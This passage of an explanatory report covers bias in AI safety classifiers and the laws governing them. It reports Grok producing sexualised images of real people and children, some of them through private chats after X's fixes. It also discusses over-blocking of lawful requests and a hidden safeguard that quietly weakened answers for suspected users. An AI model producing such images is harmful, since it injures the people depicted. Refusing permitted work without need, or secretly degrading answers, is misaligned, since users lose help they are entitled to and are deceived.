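Urdu and Arabic had higher rates than English, but this doesn't necessarily mean better protection, because the test contained no harmless requests. A classifier that was more likely to flag any Urdu text, harmful or not, would also have scored higher. Achara and Chhabra cite research that found a difference like this in Perspective, which was more likely to flag German than other languages. To distinguish better detection from over-blocking, an audit needs harmless texts in every language, as UbuntuGuard had for its African languages.

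### Refusals by the main model

Even without a classifier, a product can also treat people unequally if its main model refuses some groups' requests more often than others'. These refusals need separate tests, because changing the classifier won't fix them. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, points out that many audits discard refusals as missing data. Such an audit can't detect when one group gets fewer answers.

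In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond when a user states their background and when the user's dialect suggests it. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English.

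The models refused more often when users stated a Black identity. When users wrote in dialect, the models almost never refused, but their answers were more negative about sensitive subjects. The study used invented phrases, such as "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which may not be typical of how people write to a chatbot.

Main models also perform unevenly across languages, but they are not always weak in the same languages as classifiers. In the misinformation study by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o often wrote every false article requested in Urdu, the language in which Llama Guard 3 flagged the most requests. In Igbo, GPT-4o complied less often than in other languages, while Llama Guard 3 flagged very little. Using both models might therefore leave smaller gaps between languages than using either alone, but a deployer would have to test the combination.

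Voice assistants have a similar problem. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested eight speech models with harmful requests and stereotypes that volunteers had adapted and recorded. The models gave unsafe replies to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in French, German, Italian and Spanish. The gap may well be larger for languages with less training data, such as Igbo.

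### What reduces the gaps

The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on harmless examples from every group. Kim and colleagues tested this by retraining the model behind NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard English, its false-positive rates for dialect and standard English prompts differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The difference disappeared when they used equal amounts of standard English and each dialect.

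A much smaller change was nearly as effective. When 1% of the training data was in dialect, or about 40 of roughly 4,150 prompts, the average difference was only 0.1 points. At 0.5%, the difference was 5.2 points, and drawing equally from each dialect during training reduced it to 3.0. A more complicated method that concentrates on the worst-served group reduced it to 2.9.

These results are probably better than a real product would get. The same model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. The harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the source instead of the harm. The task was also probably easy, since the classifier was almost 100% accurate.

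GGuard shows that a large and varied dataset isn't enough to make a classifier treat groups equally. Machlovi and colleagues trained it on more than 130,000 prompts covering 106 kinds of harm. They balanced safe and unsafe examples within each source, but they don't describe doing so for each group. Half of a dataset's examples can be harmless even if most of its sentences about Muslims are hateful. OpenAI addressed this kind of imbalance more directly in an early fix for the phrase "black women", which used harmless template sentences, but the fix only partly worked.

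There is less evidence for local-language training. *MrGuard* (2025) trained a guard model to reason about prompts in several languages, gradually adding examples with more local culture and language. It reports that the model outperformed other guard models on multilingual tests, including prompts that mix languages. But it leaves further work on languages with little training data, where the gap is often worst, to future research. It also used a single language model to check whether translated examples still had the right label, so that model's mistakes could have entered the training data.

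A deployer can't tell whether any of these remedies has worked without testing each group separately, and small groups make that difficult. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit that needs only a product's logged decisions, correct labels and a list of groups, so an outsider can do it without access to the model. The audit's smallest language group had twelve harmless items. If a classifier flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate for that group could still be about 20%. To measure a rate of 5% to within two points, a tester would need about 450 harmless items from each group.

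The deployer also has to decide what to do when a test finds a gap. Setting a separate threshold for each language is fairly easy to defend, because the same score can mean different things in Igbo and English. It is much harder to justify different thresholds for texts about different religions, since the product would then treat two sentences differently when only the religion they mention differs.

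### What the vendors disclose

Vendors could spare deployers some of this work by publishing results for each group. When Hartmann and colleagues compared the documentation of the five services in 2024, only Perspective's covered ethical concerns and known weaknesses in any detail. It also included advice for deployers on choosing thresholds. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI didn't explain how they defined hate speech, and none of the five published a full fairness evaluation.

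Google told customers that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy" and left them to test and choose their own thresholds. OpenAI advised developers to split long texts into chunks of under 2,000 characters, but did not say what to do if the service flagged only one chunk. This omission matters for counter-speech, because the chunk with the quoted slur may not include the sentence that condemns it.

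The audit includes no replies from the vendors. It recommends that they recalibrate their classifiers with help from affected communities, test for the biases it found, and tell customers which kinds of hate the training data covered. For example, a deployer who knew that a classifier was trained only on open insults could add a second check for coded ones.

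## What does the law require?

Most laws in this area require a company to prevent certain harms and let it choose how, and few require it to run a classifier. Some list filtering as one acceptable method, but none of the laws in this table sets a maximum miss rate or false-positive rate.

| Law | Applies from | Maximum penalty | What a wrongly blocked user can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on "nudification" systems | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Nothing |
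| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Nothing |
| EU Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | 6% of worldwide turnover | Reasons and, on public platforms, an appeal |
| UK Online Safety Act | 17 March 2025 for illegal content | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | An answer to a complaint, if the Act covers the service |
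| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Nothing |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | 1938 for deceptive practices | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it | Nothing directly |

Where the table gives two amounts, the higher one normally applies.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to alter it. Grok altered photos to show children undressed, in sexual positions and sometimes being hurt, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. That figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualised images of children, extrapolated from a sample of Grok's images over 11 days, and some of them may fall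 outside the legal definition of abuse material.

An input check on the text alone would have missed many of these requests, because a prompt like "Put her in a bikini" is harmless if the picture shows a cartoon character or a consenting adult. The classifier also has to check the uploaded photo and the generated image, and even those don't show whether the person consented.

X first put the responsibility on its users, warning in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026) reported that on 7 January Grok was still making sexualised images of famous women and minors. Two days later X limited image requests to paying subscribers. On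 14 January it said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing.

Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with fully clothed photos of themselves and their colleagues, and told it that the people in them did not consent. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later in the month. By then, X had largely stopped Grok's public account from producing such images, but users could still get them from the chatbot in private.

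Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation in January and published its latest update in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and is examining whether X assessed the risks before it added Grok's features. In February, 61 privacy authorities issued a joint statement, reported by Biometric Update, reminding companies that existing law applies to image generators. Vergnolle calls the Commission's investigation a stress test, and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

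### The EU ban on "nudification" systems

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on AI "nudifier" apps, and the Council, which represents the member states, introduced one in March 2026. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the EU's ban to the outrage over Grok.

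The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the EU market in either of two cases:

1. The company intends the system to make such material.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

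In the first case, safeguards therefore make no difference, and an app sold for undressing strangers is illegal however good its filter is. In the second case, which fits a general image generator such as Grok, a company breaks the ban only if it lacks adequate safeguards. If it has them, an occasional image getting through does not break the ban. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, called it an "outright ban" in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. That description suits dedicated apps better than general-purpose ones.

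The regulation's introductory recitals, which guide courts but are not binding like the articles, list measures that could count, including refusal training, prompt guardrails, "content classification and filtering mechanisms" and systems for detecting abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A company must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around its measures. As written, then, the rules do not let a company comply merely by having a filter. X's January fixes would have been hard to defend under this test.

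How well a filter must work is less clear. Suppose an image service handles a million edits a day, 5,000 of which are attempts to undress someone, and its filter stops 99% of those attempts. The service would still make 50 fake nudes a day, or about 18,000 a year. The company could argue that the filter had sufficiently reduced the likelihood of such images, while the victims could argue that it did not "reliably prevent" them. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

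A developer may release a downloadable image generator together with a classifier, but anyone who downloads them can choose not to run the classifier. The regulation is unclear on whether this counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, the developer has complied, even though the classifier won't stop anyone determined to misuse the model.

The ban on use applies only to deployers who intend to make the prohibited material. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). A pupil who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo would therefore be subject to criminal law rather than the Act.

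### Who protects the harmless image?

The recitals list several lawful uses: medical simulations, virtual clothes fitting, images made with consent, and nude art that depicts no identifiable person. But the ban does not require companies to allow any of them. If the filter in the example also blocked 1% of the 995,000 harmless edits, or nearly 10,000 a day, no authority could fine the company for it. In the cost rule for thresholds, the law raises λ, the cost of a miss, without changing the cost of a false alarm. Blocking all nudity is therefore the cheapest way for a company to avoid a 7% fine.

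The EU defends the ban as proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and requires only reasonable measures. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions, welcomed the ban but wanted it drafted so that it would not catch legitimate uses (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but argues that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure and that companies may still export systems that the EU prohibits at home. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Finland opposed adding prohibitions that might delay the rest of the package, while Ireland supported this one.

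The strongest argument in favour is that other measures come too late. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images live on a site, and for many others the researchers found just a search result or a page linking to a nudification tool. The victims had to find the material and report it themselves, mostly to small sites outside Europe.

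Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban began to apply, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but these sites are the easy cases in law because their purpose is clear without assessing a filter. The difficulty is reaching their owners, so the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps out of app stores, search results and social networks, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court.

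Shultz and colleagues point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing these images, whereas American and British rules now require removal within 48 hours. The American rule, in the Take It Down Act of 2025, further encourages blocking. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful, and the Act gives the person who posted it no right to appeal.

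### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. All these companies must document their models and give product developers the information they need. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them against attack, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

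Companies can show that they comply with these articles by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. The articles don't mention filters, but the code lists monitoring and filtering of a model's inputs and outputs among possible safety measures, along with training the model to refuse and releasing it in stages. The measures must withstand jailbreaks, so a classifier that scored well on ordinary messages but failed under attack would not meet the code's standard.

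The code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and large-scale manipulation. It leaves out self-harm. It also does nothing for the biology teacher whose questions Fable 5 passed to a weaker model. A regulator could find Anthropic's June classifiers exemplary because they were broad and hard to break, without asking how many harmless questions they diverted. The argument for this one-sided approach is that a user who dislikes an over-cautious model can switch to another, while the victims of an attack had no choice. That argument is weaker if every leading model has the same restrictions.

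### The right to reasons and an appeal

The Digital Services Act, or DSA, comes closest to regulating a filter's mistakes. It governs companies that carry or store what their users provide, and its duties grow with the kind of service:

- A **hosting service**, which stores users' content, must explain a removal, suspension or ban that it bases on that content. The explanation has to cite the rule and disclose any use of automated tools.
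- An **online platform**, which also spreads content to the public, must let users complain free of charge for at least six months. It may not decide the complaint by software alone. Users can then go to an independent dispute body.
- A **very large platform**, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce the risks it creates and pay for yearly audits.

Companies above a certain size must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by EU language. This requirement is one of the few legal responses to the evidence of unequal errors. No such rule covers dialects or languages from outside the EU, such as Igbo.

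X is a very large platform, so all of this applies to posts there, including Grok's public ones. The DSA is harder to apply to a private chatbot. Stored chats arguably make it a hosting service, and OpenAI publishes DSA reports, so a banned ChatGPT user in the EU has a good claim to a statement of reasons. But the rules on complaints probably don't apply, because a private conversation doesn't spread anything to the public. The duty to explain may not apply either when a classifier wrongly blocks a reply, which is the most common mistake a chatbot's classifier makes, because the company has withheld its own model's text and removed nothing that the user provided.

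Where the rights do apply, courts can enforce them. In July 2024, an Amsterdam district court ruled against X after its software had restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a doctoral student, over a post about the EU's plans to detect child abuse material. X had not given him proper reasons for the restriction.

Critics of these duties argue that attackers can use detailed reasons to work out where the threshold is. A company can address much of that concern by telling users which rule it applied without revealing the classifier's score.

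Regulators also judge safeguards by their results under the DSA. On 3 December the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's measures against scam advertisements were not effective enough (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It faulted Meta for failing to adapt even though the risk had appeared in four annual reports. Meta can still contest the finding. For an AI system inside a very large platform, the amended AI Act makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the first step. This would apply to the next Grok.

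The DSA is also relevant to flagged chats because it requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life to tell the police promptly. Suspicion is a lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's reviewers looked for before Tumbler Ridge.

### British law and the private chatbot

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social networks and search engines. In 2024 Ofcom explained that the Act also covers a chatbot if users can share its output or their own custom bots with one another, if it searches several websites, or if it can generate pornography. A chatbot that only has one-to-one conversations with users could meet none of these conditions. After the Grok images, ministers said in February 2026 that they would close this gap for illegal content.

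Services within the Act must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. A company that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having complied. This rule gives companies certainty and lets Ofcom raise standards for all of them at once. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. But the rule can reward companies for having a filter rather than a good filter, because a company that follows the code counts as having complied even if its own results are poor.

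The Act gives wrongly blocked users more protection than the AI Act does. Companies must consider freedom of expression when they choose safeguards, and they must handle complaints from people whose content they removed as illegal or whose accounts they suspended over it. As in the EU, these rights cover content that users post, so they do little for someone whose chatbot declines to answer.

The Act also gives Ofcom an unusual power to order a service to use "accredited" technology to find terrorist or child abuse content. To be accredited, the technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which would stop a company from satisfying the law with a filter that barely works. But measured accuracy depends on the test, as Llama Guard 3's scores showed, and a vendor could tune its product to whichever test the regulator picked. A standard would therefore need secret test items and separate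 limits for misses and false alarms.

### California's rule on self-harm

SB 243 applies to "companion chatbots", which give human-like answers and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and most characters in video games. To offer a companion chatbot, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must publish the protocol, which must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

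From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number is a poor measure of whether the detection works. For example, two chatbots that each have 1,000 users in crisis could both report 1,000 referrals. The first might show a helpline to 900 of those users and to 100 people who don't need it, while the second might show it to only 100 of those users and to 900 people who don't need it.

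As the Raine case suggests, a product could meet the referral duty repeatedly and still fail a user. The wider duty to prevent self-harm content requires more, but the law sets no measure of success. The law's defenders can reply that nobody knows how to measure a prevented suicide, that a mistaken helpline message does little harm, and that published protocols let outsiders compare companies. The risk of over-blocking comes from the wider duty, because a cautious operator could stop its chatbot from discussing a friend's suicide with a grieving user, who would have no claim under the law.

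### When a claim about a filter is deceptive

The United States has no general federal law on AI safeguards, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

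Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Intent is irrelevant, and a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. For example, a vendor might tell schools that its classifier "blocks 95% of harmful messages" based on a test full of open insults. If the classifier catches only 40% of the harmful messages pupils actually write, a school that buys it is not getting the product the vendor described.

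The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector suited only academic writing and was right just 53% of the time on general text. It had earlier acted against IntelliVision for claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias. A vendor that calls its classifier "fair" without error rates for each group risks similar action.

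Under this approach, the FTC can punish a company for exaggerating how well its filter works, but not for having a bad filter. A company that makes no claims is hard to accuse of deception, so strict enforcement could lead vendors to publish fewer figures when buyers need more. The FTC can also call a practice unfair even if the company made no false claim, but it must then show substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits.

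Deception law could in principle also protect users who are wrongly blocked. A company that sells access to its best model but secretly weakens its answers to people it suspects, as Fable 5's hidden safeguard was designed to do, withholds information that paying customers would want. The company can avoid that problem by using a visible fallback and notifying the user, because deception law doesn't require it to answer the question.
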